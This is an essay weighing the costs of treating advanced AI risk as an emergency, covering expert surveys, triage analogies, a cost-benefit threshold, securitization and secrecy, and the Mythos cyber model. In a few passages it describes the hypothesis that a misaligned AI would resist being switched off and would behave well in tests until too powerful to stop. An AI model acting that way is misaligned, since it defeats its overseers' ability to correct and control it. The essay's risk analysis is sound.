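# The costs of treating advanced AI risk as an emergency if the alarm is wrong

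## What does it mean to treat AI risk as an emergency, and to be wrong about it?

Some researchers, company heads and politicians believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and that governments should treat this risk as an emergency. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a "national emergency" on the US Senate floor and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

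The proverb assumes that the safe course has few downsides and that it does bring safety. Either assumption could be wrong. Even people who fear advanced AI have not settled how serious those downsides would be if their fear were misplaced.

Sanders's declaration of an AI emergency had no legal force. Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, and the Senate took no vote after the speech. The bill he wants has been in committee since September, though he plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. The speech relied heavily on expert authority. Sanders cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior figures at the companies that build the technology, according to Curi (2026) in *Bernie Sanders to declare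 AI a national emergency*.

### Why people disagree about the danger

*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, makes the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction. The argument is roughly that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level, so systems that match the best human scientists would soon be followed by systems far beyond them. Developers train a neural network until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and they have no reliable way to check what goals the training has produced. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to come into conflict with the people who could stop it, and its makers might not get a second attempt. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction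 above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

Many of those who worry are less certain, and their worry is about systems that nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low", as Manx Radio reported. Hubinger was concerned about AI that builds a smarter version of itself. Many specialists share that concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics in the group were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers were.

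The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly and under human control. This takes time because someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people and firms have to reorganize their work around it. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

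Much of the dispute is about whether AI can do harm before it is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that applications spread slowly, so rapid progress in the laboratory does not by itself refute them. But they concede in a later essay that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organizations to change. Someone who fears a system that escapes control will say the same of that system. Slow adoption is a weak reply to this fear, so Narayanan and Kapoor need their other claim, that people can keep advanced AI under control.

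### What experts estimate

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the largest polls of the field. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts. The 2024 round covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog post by Alexander (2026), reports these figures as evidence that the alarm is not a marketing ploy by AI companies.

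The "over half" figure may not mean that alarm has grown. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the survey asked the question. Individual answers also varied widely. For one version of the 2023 question, which 1,321 researchers answered, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. A minority with very high estimates raised the mean to three times the median. Kauk also notes a roughly tenfold gap between the estimates of specialists and those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

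Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Hubinger's estimate reached the most people. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

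These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger spoke of extinction within ten years. The survey question that Kauk reuses has no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment as well as death. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is much vaguer. There is no scientific way to calculate the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, so each figure is a judgment about a technology without precedent.

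An estimate of the risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. Two people who both put it at 10% can disagree about whether to fund more research or halt development, so it matters that researchers have begun to state their views on policy too. In a survey that Sandle described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

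### Emergency framing and emergency measures

Emergency framing is the claim that a danger is so grave and so near that it takes priority over other goals and justifies departing from normal procedure. People can think the danger is grave without making that claim. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by MIRI, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those other risks and did not ask for exceptional procedures. Sanders came much closer to emergency framing by using the phrase "national emergency" and calling for immediate action.

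Departure from normal procedure is a matter of degree. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, again writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed three marks of what they call extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary. A government restricts an activity because of harm that it anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on what an AI company may release, for example, burdens the company and its honest customers because a criminal might misuse the product.
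- It bypasses normal governance, through unilateral acts such as emergency declarations and executive orders.

A measure can count as extraordinary without having all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan demand a stronger justification the more of them it has, and a stronger one still if a less restrictive alternative would do. They wrote the essay to argue against such interventions, but a supporter of emergency action can use the same scale.

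Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing of new models before release one of the mildest interventions, even when an executive order sets it up, and think good testing could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on advanced chips a modest intervention, since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. Licensing goes much further, because it would give officials continuing authority over which models a company may release. Restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also go much further.

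A ban on superintelligence, such as the permanent one in the bill that Barrett described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), fits some of the marks better than others. It is certainly precautionary, unlike the examples Sanders used in the December speech, where authorities act against an unsafe toy or a restaurant after people have already been harmed. It would not bypass normal governance, because Congress would have to pass it. The mark about responsibility is the hardest to apply, because Kapoor and Narayanan had misuse in mind, where the wrongdoer is someone other than the developer. If the fear is that a company will lose control of its own system, the ban falls mainly on the party that would cause the disaster.

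The costs depend on the measure itself rather than on whether anyone calls the situation an "emergency". A politician can use the word for a proposal that goes through ordinary lawmaking, and a president can impose an extraordinary restriction without using it.

### Four ways of being wrong

*The danger does not exist.* Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can build superintelligence in the sense its opponents fear. A law that banned only superintelligence would then do very little harm, since it would forbid something no one could make. The measures that came with it would do more. A pause would hold back useful systems, and officials would gain new powers to enforce it, which they might keep. Society would get no protection from extinction in return. Some of the spending could still be useful by luck, as when a safety test turns up an ordinary security flaw.

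*The danger exists but is far off.* Expert opinion is far from ruling this mistake out. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. For the full automation of labor, which sounds like much the same event, the median date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this gap of about seven decades to wording.

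If the later date is closer to the truth, a government that paused AI in 2027 would give up benefits long before it gained any safety. Its rules for the chips and training methods of the 2020s would probably be obsolete by the time the danger came, whereas research into controlling AI would keep more of its value. But the late date offers little reassurance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and Axios describes large advances in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research in the year to September 2026.

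*The danger is real and near, but the measures do not reduce it.* A government might restrict access to the best models to keep them from criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so the restriction would delay criminals by no more than that. The delay could still be useful if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems, but otherwise it would achieve very little.

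A ban in one country has a similar weakness when the fear is superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, assumes that avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If so, an American ban alone would stop American companies without removing the danger. Sanders has also called for collaboration with China on AI safety. When a measure fails in this way, people bear its burdens and still suffer the disaster, and they may have neglected other defenses because they thought they were protected.

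*The danger is real but smaller than the catastrophe people fear.* *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Both fall far short of extinction, and a wave of cyberattacks could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

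If the worst effects of AI are of that kind, a ban on superintelligence may not prevent them, because far less capable systems can cause them. The loss from the mistake is then whatever people gave up under the emergency measure beyond what ordinary regulation would have required, plus the harm that ordinary regulation would have prevented in the meantime. The experts also placed the centralization of power among the five most severe harms they expected, and an emergency response that gathers authority in a few hands could make it worse.

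In emergency medicine, triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Over-triage means giving emergency treatment to a patient who does not need it, and under-triage means giving routine treatment to a patient who needs an emergency response. For AI, over-triage means acting on a false alarm, where the danger is imaginary, distant or smaller than feared, and under-triage means missing or playing down a real danger. Taking ineffective measures against a real and near danger is a different kind of failure, more like rushing an emergency patient into the wrong operation.

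Over-triage and under-triage can also happen together, as when a government with limited staff over-triages extinction and therefore under-triages fraud or attacks on hospitals. Trauma surgeons knowingly accept a good deal of over-triage to miss fewer dying patients, on the principle of "better safe than sorry." This policy is sound for them because an unneeded trip to the trauma center does far less harm than a missed hemorrhage. Whether a similar policy is sound for AI depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

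## How can the cost of a false alarm be compared with the cost of a missed one?

Hospitals that treat serious injuries count both false alarms and missed ones. When an ambulance crew reports a badly hurt patient, the hospital can call out its trauma team, often a dozen or more people who leave their other work and wait in the emergency room. Staff later score how severe the injuries were. The over-triage rate is the share of call-outs that were for patients who were not severely hurt. The under-triage rate is the share of severely hurt patients who arrived with no team waiting.

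The American College of Surgeons considers an over-triage (false alarm) rate of 25% to 35% acceptable if under-triage (missed cases) stays below 5%, according to *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2021). In 2006 it accepted over-triage of up to 50%. Many hospitals are far outside this range. A Swiss trauma center had 76% over-triage and 20% under-triage (Braken, Amsler and Gross, 2018, *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*). Over-triage of children at Denmark's four main trauma centers was 81% to 95%, although more than half of the patients had no injury score (Nordestgaard, Gude and colleagues, 2026, *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*). According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that includes all of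 a region's hospitals meets the under-triage target while keeping over-triage acceptable.

### Why hospitals tolerate false alarms

Doctors accept so many false alarms because they believe missed patients are more likely to die. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* (Rehn, Eken and colleagues, 2009) covers 4,659 patients at Ulleval University Hospital in Oslo between 2001 and 2007. Of the 2,221 with severe injuries, 219 arrived with no trauma team waiting. After adjustment for injury severity, these 219 patients' odds of dying within 30 days were 2.34 times those of correctly triaged patients.

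The missing team probably explains only part of that figure. Before the adjustment, the death rates were 19% and 16%, a gap that could be due to chance. Rehn and colleagues did not adjust the death figures for age, and 34% of the missed patients were over 70, compared with 7% of the others. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* shows a similar pattern for 2023, when 36 of the 38 under-triaged patients who died were older than 64. In the Swiss study, the unadjusted death rate was lower for missed patients, at about 9%, than for the severely injured patients whom the team treated, at 24%, presumably because the worst injuries are the easiest to spot.

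An unneeded call-out costs money, takes up staff time and can leave fewer ambulances for the surrounding area, but Rehn and colleagues judge that it does not directly reduce patient safety. Braken and colleagues simulated dropping one alarm criterion, which covered people in cars or trucks that crashed at speed or were heavily damaged. Dropping it would have avoided 257 unneeded call-outs over three years but missed 8 more severe injuries. Keeping the criterion therefore meant about 32 false alarms for each additional severe injury caught, which Braken and colleagues thought was too many.

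### When false alarms cost lives

This tolerance depends on spare capacity. After a bombing, a hospital may receive more casualties than it can treat, and a surgeon who is busy with minor cuts may not reach someone who is bleeding to death. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) compared ten bombings or groups of bombings between 1969 and 1995. Only 16% of the 1,880 survivors had critical injuries. Over-triage and the death rate among critically injured survivors rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92. Both were lowest after the pub bombings in Guildford, England, where over-triage was 8% and all 22 critically injured survivors lived, and highest after the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, where over-triage was 80% and 7 of 19 (37%) died.

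There are only ten cases, and two of them had only three or four critically injured survivors, so a single death changed the rate greatly. In Beirut, the bomb also killed the doctor at the building's aid station, and six of the seven patients who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg acknowledges that a remote site has to evacuate everybody, which both raises over-triage and delays treatment. Isolation could therefore explain much of the link in such cases.

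*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) challenges Frykberg's conclusion with a computer simulation of hospitals after a mass-casualty event. Higher over-triage was associated with more deaths in some scenarios and fewer in others, depending on its cause. For example, a crew that labels more people critical will raise more false alarms but may also miss fewer dying patients. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment unit affected deaths more than over-triage did. Frykberg also cites an earlier simulation in which halving over-triage from 50% to 25% brought no improvement.

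Better judgment at the scene may reduce both errors. In Oslo, ambulance units with an anesthesiologist had 2% under-triage and 35% over-triage, while paramedics had 17% and 66%, although the two groups handled different kinds of patients. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* (Neeki, DuMontier and colleagues, 2021) similarly compares the London bombings of 2005 with the World Trade Center attack of 2001. In London, where triage teams included physicians, over-triage was 35% and 15% of the critically injured died. In New York, where firefighters and ambulance crews did most of the triage, over-triage was 70% and 38% of the critically injured died. The attacks were so different that triage is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

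### Which situation AI policy resembles

Some AI measures resemble an unneeded call-out on an ordinary night. If a government pays for research into controlling AI and the danger turns out to be imaginary, society loses some money and some experts' time. But if the government also needs those few experts to deal with fraud or attacks on hospitals, the situation is closer to an unneeded call-out after a bombing. The 2007 simulation suggests that training more experts might help more than arguing over which alarms to ignore.

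Hospital trauma care is a poor comparison for a pause on AI development or a licensing system. A trauma team can return to its other work once the doctors see that a patient is fine, but a pause or a licensing system may be much harder to undo. Hospitals also treat thousands of patients and can count their mistakes afterward, while a government deciding what to do about superintelligence has no earlier cases to count.

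### A threshold for action

A simple rule can still make the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A measure averts a share *r* of that loss and has a cost *C*, which society pays whether or not the danger is real. The expected benefit of the measure is *p* × *r* × *L*, so a government should act if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

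The threshold falls when the possible loss is larger or the measure works better, and it rises when the measure costs more. Doctors use the same logic. Gianola and colleagues explain that a trauma center with a threshold of 20% would accept four false alarms to find one patient with major trauma. At a threshold of 1%, it would accept 99.

The rule can be illustrated for AI with invented numbers, starting with a loss (*L*) of 100. Moderate preparation costs 0.1 and averts a tenth of the loss (*r* = 0.10), so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1 / (0.10 × 100), or 1%. Emergency measures cost 1 and avert a fifth of the loss (*r* = 0.20), so they are better than doing nothing if *p* is above 5%.

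A government that rejects emergency measures can still prepare. Emergency measures avert a further tenth of the loss but cost 0.9 more than preparation, so they are the better choice only if the probability of the loss is above 0.9 / (0.10 × 100), or 9%. At a probability of 6%, emergency measures have a net benefit of 0.2 and preparation has a net benefit of 0.5. Showing that emergency action is better than inaction therefore doesn't show that it is the best choice.

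These costs leave out an unlikely but serious side effect. Suppose that emergency measures have a 1% chance of permanently concentrating power in a few hands, and that this counts as a loss of 60. The expected loss is 0.6, which raises the extra cost from 0.9 to 1.5 and the threshold from 9% to 15%.

The result depends heavily on how well the emergency measures work. The table varies only the share of the loss that they avert.

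| Share of the loss averted by emergency measures | Threshold compared with preparation | Threshold with the risk of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25% | 3.75% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.12 | 45% | 75% |
| 0.10 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

In the last row, emergency measures avert no more harm than preparation does, so their extra cost is not justified at any probability. This might be true of a pause that other countries ignored.

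The value of *r* could even be negative. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can build, hold or use powerful AI, could make a catastrophe more likely. Many applications would depend on a few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every application that used it. If they are right, a higher probability of danger weakens the case for nonproliferation.

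### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the accident data behind car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither. The other terms in the rule are also very uncertain, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people lose when a government restricts AI. Some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives. If *L* is infinite, the threshold drops to zero, and the rule would approve any measure of finite cost that had any chance of helping.

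Narayanan and Kapoor also have a moral objection, which is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It is unclear how to include a violation of that principle in *C*. The principle is difficult to apply here, though, because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it.

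Research may remove some of the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further measurements showed that it would miss. A 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, depends on future events, and more observation would probably not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, is more like the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is. They therefore want governments to fund studies of how criminals use AI, monitor AI failures, and, when judging a policy, consider how much evidence it would produce.

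Astronomers agreed that a more accurate orbit would settle their question, but people who disagree about AI do not agree on what would settle theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly misaligned system to fail ordinary tests long before anyone gives it serious power. Someone who fears superintelligence expects such a system to behave well until it is too powerful to stop, so years of good test results would not reassure them much.

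A government also has to decide before the research is finished. If it turns down emergency measures, it is acting as if the probability of disaster were below the threshold (15% with the invented figures), even if no official has a number in mind. This is a good argument against treating inaction as neutral, but it does not make the published estimates any better. A government might also refuse because it doubts that the measures would work or thinks them illegitimate, and neither reason depends on the probability of disaster.

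The rule is probably more useful for finding where disagreement matters. People who put the danger at 2% and at 50% can both support the preparation in the example, which is worthwhile if the danger is above 1%, but they will disagree about the emergency measures. Even a single survey can be used to support either side. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of 5% is below both the 9% and 15% thresholds, while the mean of 16.2% is above both.

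### The value of waiting

A government can also put off the decision. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or leave it alone until people know more about its value. Because development can't be undone, there is value in waiting and keeping the choice open. Developing now therefore needs a larger expected benefit than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would suggest.

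The same reasoning can favor waiting before taking emergency measures. Suppose the probability of danger is 10%, and ignore the risk of concentrated power. Taking emergency measures now is better than preparation by 0.1, because they avert an extra expected loss of 1 at an extra cost of 0.9. Now suppose that a year of research would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, and that the measures would work just as well a year later. A government that prepares and waits would incur the extra cost only if the danger is real, so its expected gain over preparation alone would be 0.10 × (10 − 0.9), or 0.91. Even if the delay removed four-fifths of the measures' extra effect, waiting would still be about as good as acting immediately.

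Research is unlikely to give such a clear answer in a year. If the measures lose half of their extra effect in that time, waiting is better only if the research has at least roughly a one-in-four chance of settling the question. Whether to wait also depends largely on the length of the warning window, the period in which people can see a danger and still prevent it cheaply. Someone who expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly will think this window is short.

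Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support early action, because extinction is irreversible. New government powers may be hard to take back too, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The argument therefore favors a pause that expires after a year over a permanent licensing agency, if both offer similar protection. But while a pause gives researchers time to study existing models, it also prevents them from observing the more advanced models that people fear.

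### Precaution has risks on both sides

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this principle offers no real guidance, because restrictions create risks of their own. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

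Restrictions on AI can have similar effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, the people who defend important computer systems lose a useful tool, while determined attackers can train models of their own. Sunstein still accepts special precautions against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate reliably, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

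Those new dangers matter even to people who give extinction enormous weight. Suppose *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If nothing else changes, the threshold for emergency measures falls from 15% to 1.5%. But permanently concentrated power would harm future generations too. If the loss from it also rises tenfold, from 60 to 600, the threshold is 6.9%, and it stays above 6% however large *L* becomes, as long as the two losses grow in proportion.

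## Does treating AI as a security threat lead to secrecy?

People can discover that an alarm is false only if they can examine the evidence behind it. Critics of treating AI risk as an emergency fear that doing so hides this evidence, because governments and companies tend to keep quiet about anything they regard as a security threat.

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to AI. The process starts when someone with authority, such as a president or a respected scientist, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, which is traditionally the state but can also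 be humanity. The speaker adds that the danger is urgent and that ordinary procedures are too slow. If an audience, such as legislators or voters, accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that the audience would not normally tolerate.

The audience can reject a claim that something is a security threat. Max (2025) says in *High vs. Low AGI* that US efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat may fail with European companies that have had good experiences with Chinese technology. Senator Sanders declared an emergency in his speech, but Congress has not yet accepted that claim. Because success depends on persuasion, an alarm can succeed or fail regardless of whether it is true. The theory explains how an alarm gains political force, but it offers no test of whether the alarm is correct.

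Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish three ways of talking about AI, using a scheme that other researchers had applied to climate policy.

| Type of language | How the speaker describes the problem | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A direct danger to survival, often from an adversary | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action without the usual limits |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions, such as safety margins, and long-term regulation |
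| Normal politics | A manageable issue among others | Trade-offs with other goals |

Governments can make many AI rules without presenting AI as a threat to survival. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers face similar requirements. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably have to "securitize" AI, or present it as such a threat, before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

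### The language of 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from US government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", taking some from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

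The most common codes were security (1,367 uses), risk (1,135), control (659) and militarization (575). Regulation had 457 uses, threat 383 and adversary 255. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times, with threat 7 times and with adversary once. Risk was about three times as common as threat overall, which is not enough to explain why it appeared with regulation about nine times as often.

Language also varied between institutions. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Militarization made up 10.67% of its codes and regulation 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in Biden's executive order. Most of the threat-based government texts came from Donald Trump's first term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the evidence on party differences inconclusive. With so few texts,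 they cannot separate the institution's influence from the president's.

The study provides little direct evidence about secrecy. The link between threat language and secrecy comes from the theory, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not check whether officials who spoke of threats went on to hide more. They chose government documents that discussed security, risks or emerging threats, so those words were likely to be common. The raw totals also give a long report more weight than a short statement, and two outlets cannot represent the American press.

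Some of the classifications are debatable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the 2023 statement on extinction risk as threat language, partly because it compared AI risk with nuclear war, although it called for no exceptional measures.

The study is more useful on whom the speaker wants to protect. Most of the scientific texts describe a danger to humanity, which is a reason for countries to work together. Others, such as the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, describe a danger to the United States and its allies from rivals such as China. A country that fears a rival has a reason to hide its research, even if both would benefit from sharing what they know about accidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that such rivalry was the main reason earlier attempts to unite states against threats to humanity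 failed.

Secrecy that a government imposes for national reasons could also make other countries safer. If the US government made AI companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, the same protections would keep those models from criminals too.

### Safety standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups use talk of an arms race and extinction to weaken safety standards for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

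Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr believed experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Once society has set a limit, engineers can test a system against it. Under one common standard, for example, a safety system with the highest rating may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

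No such limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have instead made vague commitments, such as promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a number. Developers also offer general tests of a model's abilities in place of tests for a particular military use, such as choosing targets. The supposed race with China then becomes a reason to deploy the system quickly. Secrecy makes this harder to correct. The company keeps details of its model confidential and the military classifies how it uses the model, so few independent experts can judge whether the model is safe enough for that use.

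Khlaaf and Myers West make a better case against arms-race language than against extinction language. Believing you are in a race is a reason to deploy sooner, while many people who fear extinction want a pause or stricter tests. Vice President JD Vance, whom they quote, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests he was not worried about extinction.

They also claimed in 2025 that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data, but models have since found new attacks on cryptography. Their demand for tests of each military use remains reasonable, because an inventive model can still be unreliable in battle.

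### How secrecy can prolong a false alarm

Suppose a company announces a grave danger that is actually small. Other researchers would normally repeat the tests and find the error. If the evidence is secret, only insiders can check it, and they may share the company's assumptions or benefit from the claim. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to reassure governments about safety while they prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release may worry a government, but it also tells investors that the model is powerful.

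Officials may write an uncorrected error into laws and budgets, and later researchers may build on it. Defenders face a more immediate problem, because a hospital that hears about a serious flaw but not which of its systems has it may pay for the wrong repair.

Two cases from 2026 show how much of this happens in practice. Both are easier to assess because they concern hacking rather than extinction. Researchers can test an attack on software, but they could not directly test a claim about a future superintelligence even if its makers published everything they knew.

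### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access" and urges governments to treat such models as an urgent national security risk.

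Anthropic had a strong reason to hold the model back. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find many flaws and then get users to install the fixes. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, concludes that if the model had been widely released, developers would probably have had to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

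Skeptics suspected exaggeration. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one critic who complained that Anthropic boasted of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. But the British government did test the model, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

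Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. This part of the alarm was therefore largely justified.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

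Restricted access helped lead some skeptics to underestimate the danger of Mythos Preview. They thought it was no better than GPT-5.5, because some tests used an early version of the model and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Harder tests, and results for the version that Glasswing members received, later showed that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks. Restricted access can therefore hide evidence for an alarm as well as evidence against one.

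The restriction also left many defenders without a useful tool. Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, said that the model scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false positives, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies and governments outside the program wanted access to learn what attackers might soon be able to do. If the danger had been imaginary, these organizations would have gone without the tool without any benefit to security. Glasswing reduced that harm by giving the model to companies whose software many other people use.

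### The withheld cryptography findings

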